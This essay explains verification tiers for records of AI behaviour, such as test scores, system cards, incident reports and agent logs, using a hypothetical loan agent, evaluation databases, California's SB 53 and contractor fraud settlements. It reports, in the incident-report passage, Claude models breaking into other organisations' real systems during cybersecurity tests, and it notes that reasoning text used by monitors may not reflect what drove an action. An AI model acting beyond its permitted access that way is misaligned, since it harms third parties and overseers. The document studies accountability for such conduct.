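# Verification Tiers for Records of AI Behaviour: Unverified, Self-Reported and Third-Party Audited

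## Records of AI behaviour and the people who rely on them

Records of AI behaviour are stored accounts of what an AI system did or how it performed, such as test scores, logs of a system's actions and reports of accidents. Regulators, customers, investors and researchers use them to judge whether a system is safe or accurate enough for some purpose, because they can seldom observe the system themselves. Most records come from the company that built the system (the developer) or the one that runs it (the operator). A verification tier is a label showing who vouches for a record and who has checked it. A simple scheme has three tiers: unverified, self-reported and third-party audited.

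### The main kinds of record

An evaluation result is the outcome of a test, most often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, academics and testing organisations produce these results. The scores appear on leaderboards, in research papers and on company blogs, where customers compare products and officials look for signs of dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and sorted them by whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported scores, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups. Differences in how testers configure models can produce such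 gaps without anyone falsifying a score, and 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run.

A system card is a long document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests the developer ran. Business customers, journalists and outside researchers read it, and developers keep revising it. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) listed two substantive corrections in the card for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had rated the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions) "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low". The card had also described a change to how one benchmark was graded, but the published scores did not yet reflect that change. A reader could have caught the first mistake by comparing the summary with the body, but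 the second would have been very hard to spot without the test runs.

Risk reports go further than system cards because the developer argues from evidence to a conclusion about danger. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk from its systems, given what the models can do and what the company does to contain them. The natural readers are regulators, safety researchers and the company's own leadership. The public version has one appendix redacted.

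Incident reports cover things that went wrong. The developer or operator usually writes them, and the people harmed, regulators, legislators and rival companies read them. These reports can omit incidents that the writer's search missed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had first disclosed three, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Staff found the gap while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group, so the prospect of outside review improved the search. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

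Activity logs are unpolished running records that software keeps of an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a log should capture: inputs, the tools the agent called and with what parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. It calls for the agent's developer to build the logging and the operator to configure and protect it. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The operator's engineers read these logs, as do investigators after an accident, but few other people see them, partly because they can contain customers' private data.

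Reasoning records contain the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, which researchers call its chain of thought. They are usually part of the activity log. Developers' safety teams and automated monitors use this text to find out why a model did something, although it does not always match what drove the action.

### Why outsiders depend on the developer's account

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of the first three break-ins. The company did not release them, but assured him that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. The complaint is fair, even though he made it in an open letter meant for a public audience. With its September assessment, Anthropic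 published one full transcript and reported that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. It also agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Until METR reports, the finding about the filters remains self-reported.

Developers have decent reasons for withholding some records. Logs contain personal data and trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model could help with a weapon is itself a hazard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that much of this material should stay confidential, but they worry about the information that is made public. It rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

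The amount of published information is also modest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable because the questions and the list of companies changed, but most of the companies scored in both years did worse. Developers publish many evaluations but tend to leave out the detail an outsider would need to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Even less information is public about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations.

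Governments, like everyone else, have to make decisions about AI with limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence.

Developers have a commercial interest in their own records, because a favourable record helps sell the system it describes. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their checks, or to sign off early, so that a product can launch on time. A series of small judgement calls that all favour the developer can distort a record even if nobody lies.

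In an outside review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development, with access to some non-public material. Anthropic based part of its case on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse to support much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Given only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader with only the published report would struggle to tell that the conclusion was sound but the record offered in support of it was inadequate.

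### A lender and its million records

Businesses that will never train a model face the same difficulties. For example, a hypothetical consumer lender uses an AI agent to decide loan applications. In one quarter, the agent produces 1,000,000 decision records, each with the input, tool calls, output and reasoning text. Here is one of them in full.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number | 0417302 |
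| Time | 12 May, 14:07:31 |
| Agent version | 3.2 |
| Input | Applicant A-20931 requests $8,000 over 36 months and states an income of $2,900 a month. |
| Tool call 1 | Credit bureau lookup for A-20931. Result: existing loan repayments of $790 a month; one late payment, 14 months ago. |
| Tool call 2 | Bank statement check, last six months. Result: average income of $2,870 a month. |
| Tool call 3 | Repayment calculator for $8,000, 36 months, 12% a year. Result: $265.71 a month. |
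| Reasoning text | Income is $2,870, slightly below the stated figure. Repayments would total $790 + $265.71 = $1,055.71, which is 36.8% of income. The policy limit is 35%. A single late payment more than 12 months ago does not count under the policy. Decline on affordability. |
| Output | Decline. Reason: repayments above 35% of income. |
| Outcome | Mail tool sent the decline letter at 14:07:33. |

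Many people have a use for this record. The applicant may want to use it to contest the refusal. The lender's managers want to know that the agent follows policy, a financial supervisor wants to know that it treats applicants lawfully, and a bank considering buying the lender's loans wants to know how carefully the agent chose them.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that $1,055.71 is 36.8% of $2,870. But a reader cannot tell from the record alone whether the credit bureau returned $790, whether somebody edited the entry in June, or whether the lender deleted a few thousand unfavourable records before handing over the rest. Reading every record is also impractical, because a person who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need more than eight working years to get through the quarter.

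### First, second and third parties

The established terms for different kinds of checkers come from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines them by the checker's relation to what is being checked. The first party provides it. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party has no user's interest in it and is independent of the provider, meaning free from the provider's control or authority.

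For the loan records, the lender is the first party. The software firm that designed the agent is also a first party, since the standard lists designers and investors as examples. So is a consultant whom the lender hires and directs, even if the report is on the consultant's own letterhead. By the same logic, a company's own AI model is a first-party reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft risk report for omissions. The review took 24 minutes and contained three criticisms, which the company published. The review may well have improved the report, but it was not independent.

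The bank that might buy the loans is a second party. So is the supervisor, because ISO/IEC treats consumer-protection regulators as representatives of users. A supervisor's inspection can be far tougher than anything a private auditor would attempt, so the party labels indicate an assessor's interests but are a poor guide to its rigour.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) was an early call for third-party audits of AI. To address doubts about companies' incentives to report accurately on themselves, it called for independent auditors with privileged access to private information. It also recommended a task force to work out how to conduct such audits and who should pay for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which has the same lead author, Miles Brundage, found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products.

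### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People often use these four words interchangeably, but a label on a record is of little use to a reader who cannot tell them apart.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing a system's properties. For example, the lender could evaluate its agent by running it on 500 made-up applications and counting how many it handled according to policy. Anyone with access to the agent could do the same. If the agent followed policy in 485 cases, the result is 97%, and the reader decides whether that is good enough.

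An audit needs requirements that are set beforehand. ISO/IEC define it as obtaining relevant information and judging objectively how far stated requirements are met. An auditor of the loan records might start from a written requirement that every record match the credit bureau's files, and then compare the two. The definition doesn't specify who does the comparing. Companies often audit themselves, so anyone relying on a record labelled only "audited" has reason to ask who audited it.

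Certification is a formal statement by a third party that the requirements are met. When the first party issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* that a test result is neither, though it can serve as the basis for either. They also warn about scope, using the example of a coffee pot, where a safety standard that covers only the cord gives no confidence in the heating element. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives information security management, under ISO/IEC 27001, as a common subject of certification. The lender could hold and display that certificate, without meaning to mislead anyone, even if nobody had ever compared its loan records with the facts.

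Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. It applies to the auditor or certifier, so a lender that advertises an "accredited AI agent" is misusing the word.

### The three tiers

The tiers are meant to let a reader of record 0417302 see who is answerable for it and who else has checked it.

The record is unverified if no identified party has taken responsibility for it and nobody independent has checked it, as with a copy leaked anonymously. It is self-reported if the lender, as operator, or the agent's developer states that it is correct and is answerable for that statement. It is third-party audited if an independent auditor has examined it against stated criteria and signed a conclusion. The text could be identical in all three cases, so the reader needs the label to know which tier applies.

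## Deciding what a verification label vouches for

Imagine that the lender marks its file of 1,000,000 loan records "verified" and sends it to the bank that might buy the loans. The bank could reasonably take that word to mean any of six things:

- Origin: the lender really did send the file.
- Integrity: nobody has changed the records since the agent produced them.
- Completeness: no records are missing.
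- Accuracy: the records match what happened.
- Reproducibility: someone who repeated the work would get the same result.
- Soundness: the records justify the conclusion that the lender draws from them.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of check, and a file can pass one check and fail the next.

### Six claims about the loan records

Origin is usually the easiest to establish. If the file arrives from the lender's official account, the bank knows whom to hold responsible for it. But that doesn't show the records are unaltered, because the file would still have come from the lender if an employee had edited record 0417302 in June.

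Even if nobody edited a record, the lender could have deleted the records of 3,000 badly handled applications before sending the file. The remaining 997,000 records would be exactly as the agent left them, so the bank could not discover the deletion by reading them. It would need a separate count of applications to compare with the number of records.

A complete and untouched file can also be wrong. Perhaps the bureau returned repayments of $490 for this applicant, but a faulty lookup tool passed on the previous applicant's $790. The agent then reasoned correctly from the wrong number. With the right number, repayments would have been 26.3% of income, well under the 35% limit, and the applicant should have got the loan.

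Accuracy also depends on what the record is supposed to match. If the bureau did return $790, the log entry is accurate, even if the bureau's files are out of date and the applicant owes less. An auditor who compared the log with those files would find nothing wrong.

Accurate records are not always reproducible. By September the applicant might have paid off a loan, and the bureau would then return $610. If the lender reran the application at that point, repayments would be 30.5% of income and the agent would approve it, but the May record would still be accurate for May.

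Published test scores have the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, a language model with two reported scores on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because of the evaluation harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers. Each score may accurately report what one harness measured, but a reader who knew only the name of the test could not have predicted which score a rerun would produce.

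Finally, someone can draw a poor conclusion from a reproducible result. The lender might report that 99% of its new borrowers have made every payment so far, and conclude that the agent picks reliable borrowers. Anyone with the payment data could recompute the 99%, but the loans run for 36 months and none is more than a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the borrowers are reliable.

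Batzner and colleagues describe a subtler case involving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. For the model Llama-2-7B, one script gave 5.47 and another gave 8.79. The total prediction error was identical, but the first script averaged it over tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and the second over whole words. Both numbers are correct and repeatable, and the difference between them does not mean that one version of the model was worse.

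The six claims are listed in a convenient order, but a later one can hold when an earlier one does not. For example, a record leaked anonymously may be accurate even though its origin is unconfirmed. A conclusion can also be right when the evidence offered for it is weak, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey.

### Two "verified" marks with opposite meanings

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its Community Evals feature shows benchmark scores on a model's page and collects them into leaderboards. Anyone can propose a score for any model by submitting a small text file, which needs only the name of the benchmark, the task and the score.

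Some scores carry a "verified" badge. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the badge appears when the file includes a valid cryptographic token showing that the evaluation ran in HF Jobs, the company's computing service. The evaluation must also have used Inspect AI, open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The badge is decent evidence that a real run took place, and a developer cannot earn it just by typing in a number.

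The badge doesn't show whether a page lists all of a model's scores. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reports that a model's owner can reject proposed scores or hide results. A page with five verified scores might therefore be missing three others that the owner rejected or hid.

Hugging Face has not always described the badge consistently. Its guide for programmers, *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, says the "verified" field shows whether a result "has been independently verified". This overstates the badge's stated condition, which covers only where the evaluation ran and with what software. A developer can start the evaluation itself, and nobody at Hugging Face has to look at the result. The token had a different purpose in *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, an automated notice from Hugging Face to a model's owner,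 where it showed that the company's own automatic evaluator had produced the score.

Two of the other badges give some help with origin and accuracy. A "source" badge links to the evaluation logs or an outside page, where readers can look for the evidence. A "community" badge marks a score that somebody has proposed but the model's owner has not yet accepted. Once the owner accepts it, the badge no longer applies, so an outsider's score can appear beside the developer's own with no badge to distinguish them. The file's version history still shows who added each score, but few readers are likely to open it.

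The public website for Evaluation Cards, the project that Reuel and colleagues described, also marks results as verified. According to *Get a verified checkmark*, a guide from EvalEval, the research coalition behind the site, an organisation earns the mark by submitting its results through a Hugging Face account associated with it. The checkmark means that the numbers "come straight from the source". This guards against impostors and middlemen who copy scores incorrectly, but it confirms only where the results came from. A developer could still earn the mark for a badly designed test or a mistyped score.

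The Hugging Face badge gives readers evidence beyond the submitter's word that the run took place, while the Evaluation Cards checkmark confirms who is reporting the score. Here is how four scores would fare if someone submitted each to both sites, with a valid token for any test run in HF Jobs.

| How the score reaches the sites | Hugging Face "verified" badge | Evaluation Cards checkmark |
|---|---|---|
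| The developer runs the test on its own computers and submits the score from its official account. | No | Yes |
| An unaffiliated user runs the test in HF Jobs and submits the score from a personal account. | Yes | No |
| The developer runs the test in HF Jobs and submits the score from its official account. | Yes | Yes |
| An unaffiliated user copies the score from the developer's blog. | No | No |

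EvalEval has built a converter that lets contributors send the same results to Hugging Face. The same number can therefore appear on both sites but be marked "verified" on only one, and a reader who assumed that the word meant the same thing on both would think one site had made a mistake.

The checkmark also conflicts somewhat with EvalEval's guidance to developers elsewhere on the Evaluation Cards site, which describes a category of results that come only from the developer as "impressive, but uncorroborated". A developer could have a checkmark beside every score in such a category. Both organisations openly publish what their marks mean, but many people will see the mark without reading the guide.

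### The evaluator's relationship to the model

Outside testers can earn the checkmark too, so it does not show whether a score came from the developer or from someone independent. Evaluation Cards takes that information from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for test results. Every entry in the database must fill in a field called `evaluator_relationship` with one of four values:

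- `first_party`: the model's developer ran the evaluation.
- `third_party`: an independent party ran it.
- `collaborative`: the developer and an outsider ran it together.
- `other`: none of these fits.

The paper by Batzner and colleagues also mentions a value called "self", for evaluations run by whoever contributed the entry, but the format does not include it. Leaving it out is probably better, because a contributor could be either the developer or an outsider.

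This field is more informative than a checkmark because it answers one definite question. But whoever submits the entry supplies the answer, which Reuel and colleagues list as a key limitation of the information they display about a score's source. The database's automatic validation checks that the required fields are present and that each value is on the permitted list, so an entry would pass even if a developer had put `third_party` for its own test. A maintainer also reviews each submission and might catch an obvious case.

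The field also covers only the evaluator's relationship to the model. An academic group that tests a model on a benchmark the group created counts as a third party, although it has some interest in making the benchmark look important. One contributor raised this gap in EvalEval's *Review summary*, a July 2026 collection of comments on the format. The value `collaborative` is vague. It could mean that an outsider borrowed the developer's computers or that the developer wrote half the questions.

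Aggregators also make the label ambiguous. The website LLM Stats gathers scores from many sources, including developers' own announcements. If it republishes a developer's score, a contributor might enter `third_party` because LLM Stats is independent, or `first_party` because the developer ran the test. Contributors to the project had complained of inconsistent entries, and the complaint was still open in mid-July. A proposed fix would set the value by comparing the original evaluator with the model's developer, and would record LLM Stats separately as the aggregator. This seems right, since a developer's score is still self-reported when another site republishes it.

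Every Eval Ever does more to protect the integrity of its records than to establish their accuracy. Its rules forbid changes to an entry once the maintainers have accepted it. A correction becomes a new entry linked to the old one, and a withdrawn entry stays in the database with a note. When two valid runs give different results, as with the two LLaMA scores, the maintainers keep both and do not rule on which is correct.

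A more basic omission is that `evaluator_relationship` has no value to show that someone checked a test. If an auditor spent a month reviewing a developer's test, the entry would still read `first_party`, like an entry nobody examined.

### Who made the record and who checked it

The three verification tiers combine two separate things: whether a record was checked and who made it. "Self-reported" indicates who stands behind the record, usually the party that made it, while "third-party audited" indicates who examined it afterwards.

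The distinction between who made a record and who checked it hardly matters for the loan records, because only the lender's systems can log the lender's decisions, so only the checker varies. Tests, however, can also be run by an outsider. Either the lender or an outside laboratory could have run the earlier test, in which the agent handled 500 made-up applications and followed policy in 485. In both cases, an auditor might or might not have examined the work.

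| Who ran the test | No independent check | Checked by an independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | Self-reported | Third-party audited |
| An outside laboratory | No tier fits | Third-party audited |

The laboratory's unchecked test fits none of the three tiers. It is not unverified, because the laboratory has put its name to the result. It is not self-reported, because the laboratory neither developed nor operates the agent, and nobody has audited it. Many people would call it "third-party verified" anyway, and a reader could easily take that to mean an audit.

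The difference affects how far a reader can rely on the 97% figure. If the lender ran the test and an auditor reviewed it, the auditor can establish that 485 is the correct count and that the lender did not quietly discard a worse run. But the lender wrote the applications and may have written easy ones. Unless the audit criteria cover the choice of applications, the auditor could approve an accurate report of an easy test.

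If the laboratory ran the test, it chose the applications itself and had less reason to make the agent look good. But nobody has checked its work, and independent testers also make mistakes.

Batzner and colleagues found an example in the records of HELM, a public project based at Stanford that tests other organisations' models. They reran three models on fourteen of HELM's benchmarks and compared the answers one by one. On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's official records for Pythia, a family of openly available models, contained empty answers that had all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. The zeros apparently came from a fault in how HELM ran the model. HELM had no stake in Pythia's score and `third_party` was the correct value, but the record was still misleading until somebody checked it.

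The rerun also showed how hard such checking can be. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two sets of results could not be compared. Both runs had followed the same procedure, but a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the runs selected different examples. Where the original records lacked details of how the model had been served, the comparison could reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause.

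An outsider's test and an audit of the developer's own test protect against different problems. A bank should prefer the laboratory's test if it suspects the lender of choosing easy applications, and the audit if it is more worried about careless counting or discarded runs. If the loans are valuable enough, the bank might want both, with the laboratory running the test and a separate auditor examining the laboratory's work.

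### One label or several fields

There is a good case for keeping a single label. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, every policy participant raised the need for clear takeaways, because officials have little time to piece together technical details. A single label is also easy to write into a rule or a contract. The bank could agree to buy only loans with third-party audited records. A clause listing minimum values for a dozen fields would take longer to negotiate and be easier to get wrong.

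People also often leave fields blank on long forms. In the Every Eval Ever database, 98% of entries either omit the platform that served the model or list it as unknown, although the same model can give different answers on different platforms. Separate fields also let a seller choose which results to emphasize. A lender whose file had passed only an origin check could print "origin verified" in large type and put the other five claims in small print.

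Different readers need different claims verified. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal cares whether one record is accurate and hardly at all about the others. A supervisor looking for unlawful treatment cares a great deal about completeness, because a dishonest lender would be most likely to delete the worst cases. A single label could serve both only if it required checks of all six claims, and then very few records would earn it.

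People are also likely to read a general label too generously. Reuel and colleagues worry about this in their project, which measures how fully each benchmark's documentation has been filled in. They call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with missing records. A developer could present a high documentation score as proof of a rigorous test, which they call safetywashing. They therefore award no grades or pass marks and instead show separately whether an outsider could rerun the test, how well it is documented, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. They concede that some readers may still draw the wrong conclusion.

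On balance, the separate fields should come first, because a label can be worked out from them but not the other way round. One contributor to the July review of Every Eval Ever similarly suggested replacing `evaluator_relationship` with the names of the evaluator, the dataset's creator, the model's creator and whoever submitted the entry, which would make the relationship "a simple computation". The same contributor noted the drawback that people type names inconsistently.

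The lender could still put a short label on its file for readers in a hurry, and list underneath who made the records, who checked them and which of the six claims the check covered. The Evaluation Cards site similarly offers a plain-language summary view and a more technical research view of the same records. If an auditor had only compared a sample of the lender's records with the credit bureau's files, the list would name the lender as maker and the auditor as checker, and would mark accuracy as checked and completeness as unchecked. The bank would then know to ask about deleted records before it bought the loans.

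## Unverified and self-reported records

Suppose an anonymous account posts a spreadsheet of 2,000 of the lender's loan decisions on an online forum, and it seems to show that the agent turned down people who met the policy. The spreadsheet might be genuine, and a supervisor who saw it would have good reason to ask the lender for the originals. But an unverified record like this is a poor basis for a decision, because the poster loses nothing if the numbers are false and nobody can ask how the poster chose those 2,000 decisions.

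A spreadsheet that the lender's staff email to the bank without comment is only slightly better. The bank knows where it came from, but nobody at the lender has stated that it is correct. If a mistake is found, the lender can say the file was only a draft. For the file to count as self-reported, somebody has to make a statement about it that is specific enough to be wrong, and the lender has to lose something if the statement is wrong.

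### Six conditions for the self-reported label

In practice, this comes down to six conditions:

- A named person takes responsibility for the statement.
- The statement sets out its scope and the method behind it.
- It gives a date and the version of the system.
- The organisation keeps the evidence.
- Readers have a way to get mistakes corrected.
- The organisation faces a penalty if the statement is false.

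California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains versions of several of these. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish reports about themselves. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

The named person should have the authority to find out whether the statement is true. A chief risk officer can demand the logs and question the engineers, while a junior analyst who signs because a manager asked probably cannot. SB 53 is weaker on this point because it requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but no individual has to sign the report.

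A lender's statement that "our records are accurate" is too vague to be much use. The lender needs to specify which records it means, what it is claiming about them (for example, that none are missing) and how it checked. It also needs to give the date and the agent's version, because a July statement about version 3.2 would not cover a version that replaced it in August.

Without the evidence, nobody can test the statement later, and an auditor would have little to examine. Under SB 53, a developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full text for five years. Five years also seems sensible for the lender, because its loans run for 36 months and disputes can outlast them.

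SB 53 also lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more. The lender should go further and promise to correct its mistakes and send each correction to everyone who received the original file.

The penalty can be a contract term instead of a fine. A lender may worry more about a bank's contractual right to return the loans than about a regulator with a small budget.

A missing version number is a minor gap, because the bank can ask the lender for it. But if no person has signed the record, or the lender would face no consequences for a false statement, nobody is really answerable and the record is still unverified.

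### A declaration for the loan records

Here is a declaration that would meet all six conditions.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Responsible person | I, Dana Hollis, chief risk officer, make this declaration on behalf of the lender and am responsible for it. |
| Scope | The 1,000,000 decision records, numbered 0000001 to 1000000, that version 3.2 of the loan agent produced from 1 April to 30 June 2026. |
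| Statement | The file contains a record of every application that the agent decided in that period. The incomes, repayments and decisions in the records match the replies we received from credit bureaus and banks and the letters we sent, apart from errors of the kind described below. |
| Not covered | I make no statement about whether the bureaus' own files are correct, whether the reasoning text reflects what drove each decision, or whether our lending policy is sound. |
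| Method | Staff compared the number of records with the number of applications in our intake system, and the two matched. They also drew 400 records at random and compared each with the original replies and the letter. |
| Errors found | In 2 of the 400 records, the lookup tool had returned the previous applicant's loan repayments. We have reopened both applications and are searching for other cases. |
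| Evidence | We will keep the logs, replies, letters, application count and sample results until 30 June 2031. |
| Corrections | Anyone may report a mistake to our records office, which will reply within 15 working days. We will send corrections to everyone who received this file. |
| Consequences | If this declaration is materially false, the bank may return any affected loan for the price it paid. I may also face dismissal and legal action. |
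| Independent checks | None. |
| Signed | Dana Hollis, 20 July 2026 |

The two errors may be the most useful part. Two in 400 is 0.5%, which suggests about 5,000 faulty records in the full million, although a sample with only two errors can't give a precise figure. The bank could reasonably insist that the lender finish its search before the sale.

The bank still depends on the lender at every step. The lender's staff drew the sample and could have drawn three samples and reported the best one. The lender also runs the intake system that supplied the application count, so an employee who deleted 3,000 records could have deleted the matching applications too. But Hollis has now made claims the bank might be able to disprove, and if it does, it can return the affected loans.

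### What developers report about their own tests

Published test scores rarely come with this much detail. The Evaluation Cards study, from June 2026, measured how much is missing. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluating AI systems to draw up a list of what a good report should contain. They refined the list through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy officials, then compared the public record with the items they could check automatically.

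The scores came from the Every Eval Ever database, which draws on testing software, leaderboards and volunteers' contributions. The abstract gives 101,843 results and the main text gives 101,955, perhaps because the database grew while the paper was being written. The results cover 635 benchmarks and come from 30 organisations. English-language tests and the largest models are overrepresented.

| What the study measured | Result |
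|---|---|
| Pairings of a model with a benchmark that only one party had reported | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of comparable scores from several organisations that differed by more than 5% | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |
| Results that lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Share of those settings filled in, for scores from developers | 0.0% |
| Share of those settings filled in, for scores from outsiders on the same pairings | 16.6% |

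The 98.2% is the share of scores reported by a single source, which is often an outsider, such as a leaderboard, rather than the developer. Reporting by developers alone was most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and general benchmarks, at 12.5%. For safety benchmarks it was only 0.8%.

The last two rows of the table bear most directly on self-reports. They show that outsiders often left out basic settings and that developers did so even more often. These settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. Both a developer and an outsider had reported each of the 180 pairings in these rows, so the difference isn't merely due to developers choosing different tests.

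A field may be empty because a volunteer copied the score from a company's announcement and left out settings that the company published elsewhere. Testing software, by contrast, can export settings automatically. Even if the developer did publish the missing settings, anyone relying on these entries would not know how the developer ran the test, so the scores would fail the condition about method.

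The 51.9% figure is weaker evidence against developers than it looks. Differences in set-up, like the one behind the two LLaMA 65B scores, can explain some of the gaps, and others may be between scores reported by two outsiders. The 5% threshold also makes no allowance for chance. On a 40-question test, getting three more questions right on a second run raises a model's score by 7.5 percentage points. The 181 groups are also a small part of the database. Only 7.2% of all pairings with more than one reporter showed a gap above the threshold, probably because many of them had no two scores on the same measure to compare.

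The study gives good evidence that developers' reports are thin, but doesn't establish that their scores are inflated. To check, somebody would have to rerun the tests with the same settings, which is difficult when the entries leave the settings out.

### What a false statement can cost

SB 53 prohibits some misleading self-reports. Frontier developers, defined as those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

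The rule is fairly narrow. AGORA's text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The rule doesn't cover an inflated coding score, and it wouldn't cover anything Hollis declared about loans.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers.

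The protections for employees may matter more than the fine, because a company is much less likely to get away with a false statement if the people who know the truth can safely report it. Staff who assess or manage these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

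Vague commitments are harder to enforce. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for systems with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". A developer that writes its own criteria can leave room to dispute what they require, so a claim of compliance is worth little unless the criteria are precise.

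### Contractors who graded their own security

US government contractors can face heavier penalties when they overstate their own cybersecurity. Since 2022, the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, which targets contractors who defraud the government, against firms with poor cybersecurity, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026). A private citizen who brings the allegations receives part of any settlement.

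LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, held two Navy contracts that required it to put a standard set of security controls in place and submit a score, from -203 to 110, for how fully it had done so. In October 2021 the company gave itself a perfect 110. In February 2024 government assessors examined its systems and scored it -170. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) describes the two scores as less than four months apart, but this must be a slip, because Sidley (2026) gives the same two dates, which are more than two years apart.

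The government alleged that LOGZONE kept claiming payment until March 2025 while knowing it had not met the requirements. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144. Half of this was restitution, so LOGZONE paid double damages, although a court could have ordered triple. Arnold & Porter report that the company had received $682,193 under the contracts in the period at issue, and the settlement was about 74% of that.

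The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* shows that the case ended without a finding of liability. LOGZONE's security could in principle have been excellent in 2021 and deteriorated afterwards, though a fall of 280 points would need an explanation.

Other contractors have settled similar allegations. According to Alston & Bird, the Justice Department alleged that a contractor called MORSE had reported a score of 104 while knowing that it had too few controls to earn it. *Georgia Tech agrees to DOJ settlement* (Beard, 2025) reports that the Georgia Tech Research Corp. settled for $875,000 over an allegedly falsified assessment. Whistleblowers can receive large payments in these cases. Starks reports that the aerospace firm ILC agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over its cybersecurity, without admitting liability, and that its former director of cybersecurity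 was due $2.35 million.

The liability in these cases gives contractors a strong reason to score themselves honestly, but only if they think somebody might eventually check. Government assessors took more than two years to contradict LOGZONE's perfect score, and the Navy was paying the company in the meantime.

Suppose a lender could make an extra $2 million by hiding faulty records from a bank, but would have to pay the bank $5 million if it found out. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected cost is $1.5 million, and a lender that cared only about money would cheat. At 50%, the expected cost is $2.5 million and cheating no longer pays. The bank can therefore make the lender's declaration more credible by negotiating a larger penalty or reserving the right to inspect the records.

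### When a self-report is enough

The biggest advantage of self-reports is probably speed. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Waiting for an auditor would defeat the purpose of prompt reporting. Self-reports are also much cheaper, since a lender's staff, for example, already know where the logs are and what the fields mean.

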